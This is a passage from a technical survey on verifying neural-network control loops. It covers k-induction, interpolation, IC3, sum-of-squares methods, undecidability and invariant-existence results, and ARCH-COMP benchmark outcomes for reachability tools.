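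The guarantee is better than the one for k-induction, which may have to unroll to the length of the longest path that repeats no state. In McMillan's example, an n-bit register can take any value at any step. A path can pass through all 2ⁿ values without repeating one, although every value is one step from every other. Having B check the property only at the last step makes the queries easier but can lose the guarantee. McMillan found that the algorithm then ran forever on a few circuits with two-phase clocks.

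Over the real numbers, both halves of the argument can fail. The doubling loop has no reverse depth, because a positive x can take arbitrarily many steps to reach a bad state if it starts small enough. The loop that approaches 1 has a reverse depth of zero, since no safe state ever leads to a bad one, but R can still grow forever. Rümmer notes that systems with infinitely many states typically violate these conditions, but that the algorithm tends to do well on them in practice.

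One reason may be that an interpolant can exclude a doomed state before the unrolling is long enough to show that it is doomed. In the doubling loop, the unrolling at n = 1 is too short to rule out x = 0.1, but the interpolant x ≤ 0 excludes it anyway. McMillan reports that his algorithm often stopped at values of n well below the reverse depth. Interpolation therefore has no lower limit like the 81 copies of the network that k-induction needs for the two cars. A single copy could be enough if the solver happened to return a set that relates the gap to the closing speed in the right way, but the algorithm does not ensure that it will.

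Choosing how fast to raise n also takes judgement. Small increases waste time on runs that end in a spurious violation, while large ones can make the formula too hard to solve. The second risk is greater when every step contains a network.

A later variant avoids spurious violations. It leaves the start set unchanged and cuts a single refutation after every step, which gives a sequence of sets where one step from each set leads into the next. It stops when one of the sets lies inside the union of the earlier ones. An unrolling of n steps yields only n sets, so the variant must unroll further to get more. Grumberg, in *Model Checking*, compared the two algorithms on 136 properties of Intel processor designs. The variant was faster on all 67 false properties. On the true ones, it proved five that McMillan's algorithm did not finish and failed on seven that McMillan's algorithm proved. In one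 case it unrolled 23 steps where McMillan's algorithm needed 6. For a neural loop that would mean 23 copies of the network instead of 6, so McMillan's algorithm looks like the better starting point when the aim is a proof.

### Steering the solver towards a useful set

According to *Interpolant Strength*, by D'Silva, Kroening and colleagues, a good interpolant must be coarse enough for the search to converge quickly and strong enough to fit inside the weakest inductive invariant, which is the largest inductive strengthening of P. For the doubling loop this is x ≤ 0, so no positive t could work. For formulas with only true-or-false variables, the paper shows how to construct interpolants of different strengths from a single refutation. The user can choose among them, but doesn't know the largest inductive strengthening and so cannot tell in advance which strength will fit inside it.

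A weakness of Farkas interpolants for linear arithmetic is that they merge separate facts into one sum. For example, suppose two copies of the doubling loop run side by side, with variables x and y that both start in [−1, 0] and must satisfy x + y ≤ 1. After one step, A implies that x ≤ 0 and y ≤ 0. The refutation adds these inequalities, so the interpolant is x + y ≤ 0. This set contains (2, −2), whose successor (4, −2) is bad. Keeping the inequalities separate gives "x ≤ 0 and y ≤ 0", which is inductive. *Decomposing Farkas Interpolants* (Blicha, Hyvärinen and colleagues, 2019) uses linear algebra to find and separate such independent parts of the sum. In the paper's experiments, a model checker using a portfolio of these interpolants converged immediately on some problems where the leading methods had diverged.

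Another remedy is to restrict the formulas that the solver may return. Cimatti and colleagues built procedures that keep interpolants within simple families, such as bounds on the difference between two variables. On the doubling loop, such a restriction can turn an endless search into a proof. Suppose only multiples of 1/4 may appear as bounds, and the solver still returns the weakest interpolant it can express. It returns x ≤ 1, then x ≤ 1/2, then x ≤ 1/4. At n = 4 the bound must lie between 0 and 1/8, and the only multiple of 1/4 in that range is 0, so the search ends with the right invariant. However, a restricted language may contain no interpolant at all. If the invariant had needed a bound of 1/3, which is not a multiple of 1/4, the method would have needed another inductive set close by.

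### Curved dynamics and smooth neurons

So far we have assumed that both the network and the system are linear once the phase of each neuron is fixed. Farkas' lemma doesn't cover the sine in a pendulum's dynamics, the square in air resistance, or the smooth units, such as tanh or the sigmoid, that some networks use in place of ReLU.

One approach uses an interval constraint solver, which starts with a box containing all possible values of the variables. The solver computes bounds on each expression over the box, discards the parts where some constraint cannot hold, and splits the rest into smaller boxes. If it discards everything, the formula is unsatisfiable, and the record of splits and discards is the refutation. Smooth units such as tanh are easy to handle, since tanh always increases and the bounds on its input directly give the bounds on its output. According to *Nonlinear Craig Interpolant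 Generation* (Gan, Xia and colleagues, 2019), Gao and Zufferey showed how to turn these records into interpolants. The interpolants are Boolean combinations of linear constraints, and the method extends to sines and differential equations.

It is limited by a tolerance δ. The solver returns "unsatisfiable" only if the formula stays unsatisfiable after every constraint is loosened by δ, so A and B must contradict each other by some margin. Gan and colleagues give two contradictory polynomial formulas for which this margin is too small. With δ = 0.001, the solver dReal3 reported them as satisfiable, so there was no refutation and hence no interpolant. A newer version had produced no output after 20 hours.

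Gan and colleagues found an interpolant for that pair with sum-of-squares programming, which does for polynomials what Farkas' lemma does for linear inequalities. Let A consist of constraints fᵢ ≥ 0 and B of constraints gⱼ ≥ 0. The task is to find a polynomial h in the shared variables such that

h − 1 = u₁f₁ + … + uₘfₘ + u₀

−h − 1 = v₁g₁ + … + vₖgₖ + v₀

where every u and v is a sum of squares of polynomials and so can never be negative. Wherever A holds, the right-hand side of the first line is at least 0, so h is at least 1. Wherever B holds, the second line makes h at most −1. The formula h > 0 is therefore an interpolant.

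For example, let A say that x lies between −1 and 1, written 1 − x² ≥ 0, and let B say that x lies between 2 and 4, written 1 − (x − 3)² ≥ 0. Then h = 3 − 2x works, because

2 − 2x = (1 − x²) + (x − 1)²

2x − 4 = (1 − (x − 3)²) + (x − 2)²

and the interpolant is x < 1.5. Here all the multipliers are 1. In general, the user fixes the degrees of the polynomials and a numerical optimiser searches for the coefficients. The hard pair above needed an h of degree 10.

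Gan and colleagues prove that such an h always exists, for some high enough degree, if A and B satisfy the Archimedean condition. This condition requires that, for some number a, the expression a minus the sum of the squares of all the variables can be written in the form of the right-hand sides above. In effect, the constraints must be enough to prove, in this form, that every variable is bounded. If a bound is known, it can be added as a constraint. For the two cars, this means capping the gap, which can otherwise grow without limit when the car behind is slower.

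The condition can also fail during the iteration, because each interpolant becomes part of the next A, and an interpolant may describe an unbounded set even when A and B are bounded. In one of Gan and colleagues' examples, the first interpolant was unbounded, so their algorithm had to continue from the exact set of successors instead. Boundedness also doesn't guarantee that the sequence of interpolants ends. In the doubling loop, for example, the spurious runs all lie between 0 and 2.

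The optimiser works in floating-point arithmetic, so the two identities hold only approximately, and an h that looks right could fail to separate A from B. The margin of 1 on each side gives some protection. In one example, Gan and colleagues bound the effect of all rounding errors on h at about 0.33, which leaves h positive on A and negative on B. They also suggest checking the result with exact symbolic computation. A proof meant to hold for all time needs either such an error bound or the exact check. Sums of squares can handle a ReLU neuron, since z = max(0, x) is the same as z ≥ 0, z ≥ x and z·(z − x) = 0. They cannot handle tanh directly, so it would first have to be enclosed between polynomials.

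A third method stays exact and needs no refutation. In *Interpolation and Model Checking for Nonlinear Arithmetic*, Jovanović and Dutertre (2021) pick a solution of B and check whether A has a solution with the same values for the shared variables. If it doesn't, their solver returns a formula that A implies and that excludes the solution of B. The procedure adds this formula to B and repeats until B has no solutions left. The conjunction of the added formulas is the interpolant. If each formula excluded only a single point, the procedure might never end, so the solver has to exclude a whole region each time. Jovanović and Dutertre show that the procedure is complete for polynomials over the real numbers, and they built it into a model checker that searches for k-inductive invariants. The method again can't handle tanh or sine, because they are not polynomials.

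### IC3: an invariant from one-step queries

IC3, also called property-directed reachability, avoids unrolling. It keeps a list of sets F₀, F₁, F₂, …, where F₀ is I and each Fᵢ contains at least the states reachable within i steps. It checks whether some state s in the last set can step to a bad state. If so, it checks whether any state in the previous set can step to s, and so on backwards. A chain that reaches an initial state is a real violation. If the chain breaks off because some state has no predecessor in the preceding set, IC3 removes that state and as many similar states as one further query can justify. When no state in the last set can step to a bad one, IC3 adds a new set to the list. When two neighbouring sets become equal, no step leaves that set, and it is an inductive strengthening of P.

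IC3 is attractive for a closed loop because every query contains a single copy of the network. The difficulty now lies in choosing which similar states to remove along with each state it finds. Removing states one at a time would eventually finish in a finite circuit but never over the real numbers, so IC3 has to expand each state into a region. Jovanović and Dutertre point out that with arithmetic this takes both interpolation and a separate generalisation step, which expands one state on the way to a violation into a set of such states. On the doubling loop, the first state to remove might be 0.75, which steps to 1.5. Removing everything above 0 nearly completes the proof, but removing only the states above 1/2, which are exactly those that step to a bad state, starts the endless halving again.

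## Mathematical limits: undecidable loops, invariants that cannot be written, and unbounded state spaces

K-induction fails on the doubling loop at every k, but a well-chosen interpolant proves the loop safe in two rounds. No method, or combination of methods run side by side, can prove every safe loop safe, even among loops in which the physical system has no dynamics of its own.

### Why no procedure decides every loop

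Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, build a ReLU controller that runs a two-counter machine. Such a machine is a numbered list of instructions acting on two counters, each holding a non-negative integer. Each instruction before the final STOP adds one to a counter, subtracts one from it (leaving zero unchanged), or jumps to another line if the counter is zero. Two-counter machines can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can determine for every one of them whether it stops.

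The state of the loop consists of the current line number p and the two counters. The network computes what these three numbers will be after one instruction, and the system simply adopts the network's output as its next state. Subtraction takes a single neuron, max(0, c − 1). To test whether the machine is at line 7, a network can compute

max(0, 1 − max(0, p − 7) − max(0, 7 − p))

which is 1 if p = 7 and 0 for every other whole number. Six hidden layers are enough for any list of instructions. If the bad states are those in which p is the number of the STOP line, the loop is safe exactly when the machine never stops. A procedure that decided safety for every ReLU loop would therefore decide whether every such machine stops, which is impossible.

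The counters can grow forever, but bounding the state space would not remove the undecidability. ReLU networks compute exactly the continuous piecewise-linear functions, and Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) prove in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* that two hidden layers are enough for all of them. Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon (1994) had already shown in *Computability with low-dimensional dynamical systems* that repeatedly applying a piecewise-linear map in two dimensions can simulate a Turing machine, the standard model of a computer with an unlimited tape.

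In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) store the whole tape in the base-4 digits of a number between 0 and 1, writing each symbol as a 1 or a 3. There is a gap between numbers that start with 1 and numbers that start with 3, so a continuous function can separate them. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting the first digit moves the tape along by one cell. The network has four neurons per layer, and its states stay in the cube [0, 1]⁴. A verifier normally starts from a box of states, and almost no point in a box encodes a tape, so the fourth coordinate permanently flags any run that reads an invalid digit.

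The question may be easier with only one state variable. The 2023 paper *Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps* describes it as a longstanding open problem even for maps with two linear pieces, possibly with a jump between them.

Undecidability is an obstacle only to proving loops safe. If a loop is unsafe, bounded model checking finds a violation at some n, which Schilling and Zimmermann prove for a class of systems that includes those whose motion is linear within each of finitely many modes. If some sound method (one that never calls an unsafe loop safe) succeeded on all safe loops, running it alongside bounded model checking would decide every case, which undecidability rules out. So k-induction, interpolation, IC3 and any combination of them must fail on some safe loops.

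A particular loop can still have a short proof, as in the two-car example, and extra structure can make a whole class of loops decidable. *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (Varonka and Watanabe, 2025) studies the piecewise-linear maps that planning algorithms apply repeatedly to estimate each state's long-run value. For these maps, an algorithm can decide in any dimension whether a given starting point ever reaches a given target, provided the target is not the point that the map leaves unchanged.

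### How a limit on the number of steps changes the problem

A query about a single pass through a ReLU network is always decidable, because a solver can try every on/off pattern. The query is NP-complete, so a computer can check a proposed violation quickly, but finding one may take exponential time. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in the original proof of NP-completeness. Their earlier paper, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), showed that one layer is enough to make the problem hard.

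Bournez and colleagues show that loops become harder to verify as the time limit grows, even when the network has only four neurons per layer. If the limit is small enough to write as tally marks, one per step, the problem is still NP-complete. If the limit is written in binary, where thirty digits can represent a billion steps, the problem is NEXP-complete, which is provably harder, and with no limit it is undecidable.

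Reachability becomes decidable again when precision is finite. In *On the complexity of bounded time and precision reachability*, Bazille, Bournez and colleagues (2016) round every coordinate down to n binary places after each step. The problem is then PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm can solve it with memory polynomial in n, though it may need exponential time.

### A safe loop with no polyhedral invariant

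Every safe loop has an inductive strengthening, namely its set of reachable states, but a solver can only use one that its language can express. A formula in linear arithmetic describes a finite union of polyhedra, each the set of points that satisfy finitely many linear inequalities. For the following loop, no such set works:

x′ = (3x − 4y)/5  and  y′ = (4x + 3y)/5

The loop starts at (1, 0) and is safe as long as x < 1.01. A ReLU network can compute the step exactly, because x = max(0, x) − max(0, −x). The step is a rotation by about 53 degrees and preserves the distance from the origin:

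(3x − 4y)² + (4x + 3y)² = 25(x² + y²)

The disc x² + y² ≤ 1 is an inductive strengthening because it contains the start, no step leaves it, and x is at most 1 everywhere in it.

The argument that polyhedra fail starts from the fact that the state never returns to (1, 0). After n steps, the state is (aₙ/5ⁿ, bₙ/5ⁿ), where aₙ and bₙ are whole numbers. The step formulas show that dividing by 5 always leaves remainder 3 for aₙ and 4 for bₙ, so y is never 0 again. The rotation angle is therefore not a rational fraction of a full turn, and repeating such a rotation brings any point arbitrarily close to every other point on its circle.

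Suppose that some finite union of polyhedra is an inductive strengthening, and let V be that set together with its boundary. V is still a finite union of polyhedra, no step leaves it, and all its points satisfy x ≤ 1.01. If V contains a point at distance r from the origin, it contains the whole circle of radius r, because repeated rotation brings the point arbitrarily close to every point of that circle and V includes its boundary. The circle contains (r, 0), so r is at most 1.01.

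V is therefore bounded, and some points of V are farthest from the origin, at a distance R of at least 1. V contains the whole circle of radius R. But only a corner of a polyhedron can be farthest from the origin, since any other point is the middle of a segment inside the polyhedron, and one end of that segment is farther from the origin. The circle's infinitely many points would therefore all be corners of V, which is a contradiction because V has only finitely many corners.

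*Semialgebraic Invariant Synthesis for the Kannan-Lipton Orbit Problem* (2017) uses almost the same rotation and notes that it preserves no polygons except the empty set, the origin and the whole plane.

Interpolation and IC3 cannot prove this loop safe in linear arithmetic, because any invariant they produced would be a finite union of polyhedra. k-induction also fails. The state (1.01, 0) is bad, and all the states leading to it are other points on the circle of radius 1.01, so each has x < 1.01 and is safe. For every k, there is therefore a path of k safe states that ends in the bad state. A solver for polynomial arithmetic can check that the disc is an invariant in a single step.

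A little damping removes the problem, for example if each step also shrinks the distance from the origin by one per cent. A regular 23-sided polygon drawn around the unit circle, with every side touching it, has corners 1.0094 from the origin, so the whole polygon is safe. One step brings every point of the polygon to within 0.9994 of the origin, which is inside the circle and so inside the polygon.

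k-induction now also succeeds, at k = 18 or sooner. Among any seven consecutive states, at least one lies within 27 degrees of the positive x-axis. Since that state has x < 1.01, it is less than 1.13 from the origin. Twelve more steps bring the distance below 1.01, and x can then no longer reach 1.01.

### What a safety margin gives

Without damping, the rotation has no margin, because a disturbance that pushes the state outward by a tiny amount at every step eventually moves it past x = 1.01. *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009) reports Fränzle's result that safety is decidable for loops on a closed and bounded domain if every loop is either unsafe or remains safe under disturbances of some small fixed size.

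The construction divides the domain into small boxes. It starts with the boxes that contain initial states and keeps adding any box reachable in one step from a point in a box already collected. Replacing one point of a box with another acts like a small disturbance, so if the loop has a margin and the boxes are small enough, the construction never adds a box that contains a bad state. There are finitely many boxes, so the process ends, and the final collection is an inductive strengthening that a linear solver can check.

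Blanc (2026) shows in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* that polynomial memory is enough to decide point-to-point reachability for robust systems on a closed box. This holds if the step function is well behaved and the robustness margin is at least 2^(−p(n)), where p is a polynomial and n is the input size.

This is consistent with the undecidability result for the cube. The network of Bournez and colleagues stores its tape in infinitely many digits, and each tape shift multiplies an error by 4, so even a tiny disturbance soon corrupts the digit being read. A physical controller that depended on such precision would be of little use. It therefore seems reasonable to look for proofs only for loops that have a margin, but nobody can tell in advance for every loop whether it has one.

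No algorithm can always tell whether a polyhedral invariant exists. Monniaux (2026) proves this in *The existence of polyhedral invariants is undecidable for linear systems* for convex polyhedra and programs in linear arithmetic with six numerical variables. An algorithm can check every candidate polyhedron in turn, which will find an invariant if one exists but will otherwise run forever. The question becomes decidable if the user fixes the directions of the faces and leaves only their positions open.

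*On the Monniaux Problem in Abstract Interpretation* (Fijalkow, Lefaucheux and colleagues, 2019) considers invariants that are finite unions of polyhedra. Whether such an invariant can prove safety is undecidable if each step can apply either of two linear maps, but decidable if there is only one map and the invariant must include its boundary. An environment that can choose between two responses may therefore make an invariant much harder to find, even without a neural network.

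### When k-induction succeeds on a bounded space

On a bounded space, we can say exactly when k-induction works. Let S be the safe region and B the bad set, both closed and bounded, and let the step function f be continuous. S and B may share a boundary, whose points count as both safe and bad. Together, S and B must contain every state that a step from S can reach. The step case for k requires that no run of k states in S leads to a state in B. The base case always holds for a safe loop, so only the step case matters.

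An infinite backward history of a bad state b is an endless sequence s₁, s₂, s₃, … of states in S such that f(s₁) = b, f(s₂) = s₁, f(s₃) = s₂ and so on. The k-induction method succeeds for some k exactly when no bad state has such a history.

For one direction, if b has such a history, then sₖ, …, s₁, b is a counterexample to the step case for every k.

For the other direction, suppose the step case fails for every k, and pick one counterexample for each k. B is closed and bounded, so we can select infinitely many of these runs whose bad states converge to some state b in B. From those we can select infinitely many whose last safe states converge to some s₁ in S, then infinitely many whose second-to-last safe states converge to some s₂ in S, and so on. At each stage only finitely many runs are too short to use. In every run the last safe state steps to the bad one, so by continuity f(s₁)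 = b. Likewise f(s₂) = s₁, f(s₃) = s₂ and so on, so b is a bad state with an infinite backward history.

The cruise controller jumps between braking and accelerating, so its step function is not continuous. The proof still works if the model allows both actions whenever the network's two outputs are equal, because the set of possible steps is then closed, meaning that the limit of any convergent sequence of possible steps is also a possible step. The proof also covers a nondeterministic environment, as long as the set of possible steps is still closed.

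The doubling loop and the rotation both have infinite backward histories within a bounded region, so boundedness alone does not guarantee a proof. If an auxiliary invariant is a closed set and excludes at least one state from each infinite backward history, k-induction will succeed for some k. The invariant does not have to exclude every unreachable state.

A loop that shrinks every state's distance from a safe resting point by at least a fixed factor at each step has no such histories. Going backwards, the distance would grow by at least that factor at each step until the history left the bounded region. Bournez and colleagues conjecture that loops which never increase distances also avoid undecidability.

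On an unbounded space, it can be impossible to select converging runs. For example, the doubling loop could include a clock t that starts at 0, increases by 1 at every step and is never negative. A bad state at time t then has at most t earlier states, so no bad state has an infinite backward history. But k-induction still fails for every k, because a run can start at time 0 with a position small enough to need k doublings to reach a bad state. The clock values of these bad states grow without bound as k increases, so no selection of them converges. Elapsed time, distance travelled and the number of packets sent can all cause this if the model includes them as state variables.

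### Finite bounds in practice

Tools also need bounds on the inputs. The on/off encoding of a ReLU neuron uses a constant M larger than any value the neuron can take, and no such constant exists if the inputs are unbounded. When Amir and colleagues looked for conditions under which Aurora fails to slow down, the user had to supply an upper limit on one of Aurora's inputs, the ratio of the packet sending rate to the arrival rate.

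Smooth networks need bounds even more. According to Bournez and colleagues, whether exact questions about tanh networks are decidable depends on unproven hypotheses. Solvers therefore typically answer only to within a tolerance, and they need a finite box to start from. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), for instance, starts one of its checks from a box in which every variable lies between −μ and μ.

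A query restricted to a box doesn't check states outside it, so the proof no longer covers a run that leaves the box. A proof for all time therefore needs an invariant that lies inside the box, and the solver must show that the next state is in the box too.

This takes some care for the two cars, because the gap keeps growing whenever the car behind is slower. Suppose the sensor reports at most 100 metres and the state contains this reading instead of the true gap. A reading of 100 then means the gap is 100 metres or more. If the cars are closing in at that point, the model must allow any next reading from 100 − 0.1·w to 100.

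The braking-distance invariant limits the closing speed w from above, since w²/2 + w/10 < 100 only if w is below about 14.04 m/s, but it sets no lower limit. Under the original equations, a car that brakes forever goes into reverse and keeps speeding up. The model therefore has to prevent the car's speed from falling below zero, where w = −28 m/s.

### State variables, neurons and steps

The number of state variables and the number of neurons affect the amount of computation differently. The cruise controller has 128 neurons but only two inputs. Each neuron in its first layer switches along a straight line in the plane, and 64 lines divide a plane into at most 2,081 regions. Within each region, the second layer adds at most 64 more lines, so the whole network has at most 2,081², or about 4.3 million, on/off patterns, far fewer than 2¹²⁸.

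In general, a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons each has on the order of n^(h·d) linear regions. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that essentially no method is faster in the worst case than checking the regions one by one, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of logical satisfiability. For a fixed number of inputs and layers, the worst-case running time therefore grows only polynomially with layer width, but each additional input or layer raises the exponent.

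Unrolling the loop k times multiplies the number of layers by k, and so multiplies the exponent in the limit on patterns by k. For the cruise controller, the limit rises from 4.3 million patterns to about 19 trillion at k = 2. If the environment has choices, each extra step also adds inputs. Aurora's network takes 30 numbers and receives three new measurements at each step, so a query with five copies of the network has 42 free inputs. With that many inputs, counting on/off patterns gives a tighter limit than counting regions by dimension.

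Non-linear dynamics and smooth neurons create a different problem, because the solver has to divide the state space into boxes. Cutting each variable's range into ten parts gives 100 boxes for two state variables and 10³⁰ for thirty. Adding neurons does not change that count, but each box takes longer to check and may need further splitting because the bounds are looser. A safety margin guarantees that a loop on a bounded domain has an invariant made of boxes, but with more than a handful of state variables, that invariant may have far too many boxes to store.

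## Tool competitions and benchmarks: how far bounded-horizon proofs reach

Most experiments on trained controllers have aimed for a proof over a fixed number of steps, which needs no invariant. Their results are the baseline for k-induction and interpolation, which also have to solve bounded formulas.

### A cart and a pole in 2015

In 2015, Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues applied bounded model checking to a cart that balances a pole (*Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*). A network with two hidden layers and smooth activation functions updated the force on the cart every 20 milliseconds. The team used iSAT3, an interval constraint solver, which works with a range of possible values for each variable.

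The plain encoding split every formula into constraints with one operation each, and it needed more than 400 of them for the motion of the cart and pole alone. For the easier of two properties, one step took 2 seconds, two steps took 95, three took 660, and four exceeded the 900-second limit. Scheibler and colleagues then added special deduction rules, which compute the whole network or one whole step of motion in a single operation. The solver now had to track only five quantities per step: the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle and angular velocity, and the force. With these rules it handled 500 steps, or ten seconds of balancing, in 75 seconds.

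The easier property asks which states the loop can reach from a given range, so the solver mostly propagates ranges forward. The harder one asks whether the loop can reach a particular set, which requires reasoning backwards from the network's output to its input. For the harder property, the paper reports results only up to 10 steps. That run took 1.7 seconds, so the time limit does not explain why the results stop there. The paper concludes that only small depths and very basic safety properties were within reach. Long horizons also needed high precision, because rounding widens the ranges at every operation. At 500 steps the solver used 1,024-bit numbers, compared with the 53 significant bits of ordinary double precision.

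### Pushing a set of states forward

Most later tools work only forwards, by reachable-set propagation, which computes the set of possible states one step at a time. If none of these sets contains a bad state, the loop is safe for the steps computed. The exact sets soon become too complicated to store, so the tool encloses each one in a simpler shape, such as a box.

The damped rotation from the previous section, which turns the state by about 53 degrees and shrinks it by one per cent per step, shows how much boxes can overestimate the reachable states. Suppose x and y both start between −0.01 and 0.01. No run gets further than 0.0142 from the origin. After one step, however, the square of starting states is tilted, and the upright box around it is 1.386 times as wide as the original square. The next step turns that whole box, including corners that no run reaches, so the box grows by the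 same factor again. At step 15 it extends past the safety limit of x = 1.01.

Researchers call this the wrapping effect. According to *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022), it gets worse with a neural network in the loop. The tool must also approximate the network, and a wider set of inputs makes that approximation looser. In an example from *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022), the error interval for the network's output grew from ±0.98 at the third step to ±4.47 at the fourth.

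One remedy is to split the starting set and follow each piece separately. For a simulated quadrotor, *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) compares the volume of the computed sets with the volume that sampled runs cover. At five times the original horizon, splitting reduced the median ratio from 18.6 to 6.2. Both figures leave out runs whose computed set had become infinite, so they understate how loose the computed sets are.

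Another remedy is to express the state after n steps in terms of the starting state and draw a box around only the final result. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) uses this approach for sets computed backwards from a target. The approach removes the growth entirely for the rotation, but for a neural loop the tool has to reason about n copies of the network at once, as in bounded model checking.

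### What the competition tools can prove

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify physical systems, with a category for neural-network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest results, from four tools on 12 benchmarks. All four (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) propagate reachable sets. The table lists the benchmarks. Some of the network sizes come from Akinwande and colleagues, who used the same systems, and a dash means that neither source gives the size.

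| System | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Horizon | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 5 s, 50 steps | all four |
| Cart with rotating arm, staying in a box | 4 | 3 × 100 | 20 s, 20 steps | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach |
| Same cart, reaching a goal (two controllers) | 4 | 3 × 20 | 5 s, 10 steps | all four |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 10 s, 50 steps | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach |
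| Aircraft collision avoidance | 3, plus last advice | nine networks, 5 × 20 | 10 s, 10 steps | false for 3 of 4 starting climb rates |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2 × 25 | 1 s, 20 steps | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | – | 1 s, 20 steps | CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach |
| Double pendulum, second controller | 4 | – | 0.4 s, 20 steps | false |
| Airplane | 12 | 100, 100, 20 | 2 s, 20 steps | false |
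| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 3 s, 30 steps | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s, 50 steps | CORA, CROWN-Reach |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s, 40 steps | none |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s, 30 steps | CORA, CROWN-Reach |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s, 30 steps | all four |
| Cart-pole | 4 | – | 10 s, 500 steps | none from the full starting set |

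immrax solves a slightly different problem, because it assumes that the controller reacts continuously instead of once per control period. Under that assumption the single pendulum violates its property. For attitude control, the immrax results contradict each other: the table lists a violation and the text describes a proof.

Many of the proofs took seconds, but the harder ones depended on splitting the set of starting states. CROWN-Reach cut the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes to cover five seconds of flight, while CORA took 33 seconds. JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting set a hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions, or a trillionth of the volume.

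The cart-pole's horizon has the most steps, again 500 of 20 milliseconds each. The property is much stricter than in 2015, requiring the cart's position, the pole's angle and its angular velocity to all stay within 0.001 of zero after eight seconds. CORA proved it for a starting set shrunk to 40% of its original width in each of four directions, or about 2.6% of the volume. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the frequent control steps make the enclosures too loose.

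The difficulty of the docking benchmark has been attributed to its non-linear speed limit, but the starting set probably matters too. Its fastest states move at 0.396 m/s, and the limit at the starting point nearest the target is 0.403 m/s, which leaves almost no room for enclosure error. JuliaReach succeeded with the range of starting velocities halved.

The benchmarks have not changed since the previous round, described in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), and the set of solved problems is nearly the same. Tools can handle far larger systems when there is no network and the dynamics are linear. For the competition's linear category, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) lists a heat-flow model with 125,000 state variables that CORA verified in 20 minutes. That proof also has a fixed horizon (40 seconds).

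### Branch and bound over the whole run

CLIPPER, the 2026 verifier by Akinwande and colleagues, can treat all the steps as one large computation. It puts linear bounds on each neuron and each non-linear part of the motion, then combines the bounds across steps. If the result is too loose, CLIPPER splits the problem in two and tries each half. It can split the range of a state variable at any step of the run, or the input range of a single neuron.

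Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on discrete-time versions of nine of the competition's systems, which gave 12 problems. Four of the properties are false in discrete time, including the single pendulum's, which three tools had proved in continuous time. CLIPPER proved six of the other eight. It took 0.5 seconds for 50 steps of cruise control, 3.5 seconds for 30 steps of attitude control, and 79 seconds for 50 steps of the unicycle. Two older tools that encode the whole run with on/off variables needed 66 minutes and four and a half hours for the unicycle. CORA was faster than CLIPPER on the unicycle, at 13 seconds, and on both navigation problems. No tool in the comparison solved the discrete-time quadrotor or docking problems.

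CLIPPER never split a neuron on these benchmarks. On the unicycle, only 7 of the 500 neurons could be either on or off within the sets it first computed, and most of the error came from the equations of motion. These proofs start from very small sets. The unicycle's is 0.05 wide in each position coordinate and 0.01 wide in heading and speed. The step case of k-induction starts from every safe state, where many more neurons can switch, so it could be much harder to prove even for a small k.

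### Training a controller for a longer proof

Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, train the controller to be easier to verify. They first aim to prove it safe for one step, then two, and so on up to a horizon K. At each stage, the training penalises the controller wherever the computed enclosure overlaps the bad states. It also revisits regions that came close to failing earlier, so that progress at step 40 does not undo the proof for step 10. If some starting states still cannot be proved safe, the method trains additional controllers for them.

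The resulting horizons were 80 steps for lane following, 50 for a car avoiding moving obstacles, 50 for each of two two-dimensional drone tasks, and 15 for a three-dimensional drone task. On the same tasks, the best of five other training methods reached 8, 13, 14, 8 and 4 steps, respectively. A drone step lasts 0.02 seconds, so 50 steps is one second of flight and 15 steps is 0.3 seconds.

To save time, the verifier stops at intermediate steps, encloses the reachable states in a box and continues from that box. For lane following with a 20-step horizon, this cut 20 rounds of training on one region from 186 seconds to 25. Restarting from boxes normally loosens the bounds, but this method also trains the controller to keep the boxes small. The longer horizon reduced the reward in lane following, where the average was 214, compared with 383 for the best alternative.

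The proofs apply to simplified motion models, which are ReLU networks with two layers of 6 to 16 neurons. In tests from ten million sampled starting states, the controllers stayed safe for all 500 steps of an episode. This is encouraging but does not prove safety after step K. Wu and colleagues call their guarantee clearly weaker than an invariant. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) extends the approach to controllers that use camera images, where K-step safety holds only with high probability.

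### When a bounded proof covers all time

A safety proof for n steps holds for all time if every run ends within n steps. The same is true if every reachable state is known to be reachable within n steps of the start, a bound called the completeness threshold in bounded model checking. For a control loop with real-valued states, such a bound usually has to come from the physics of the controlled system.

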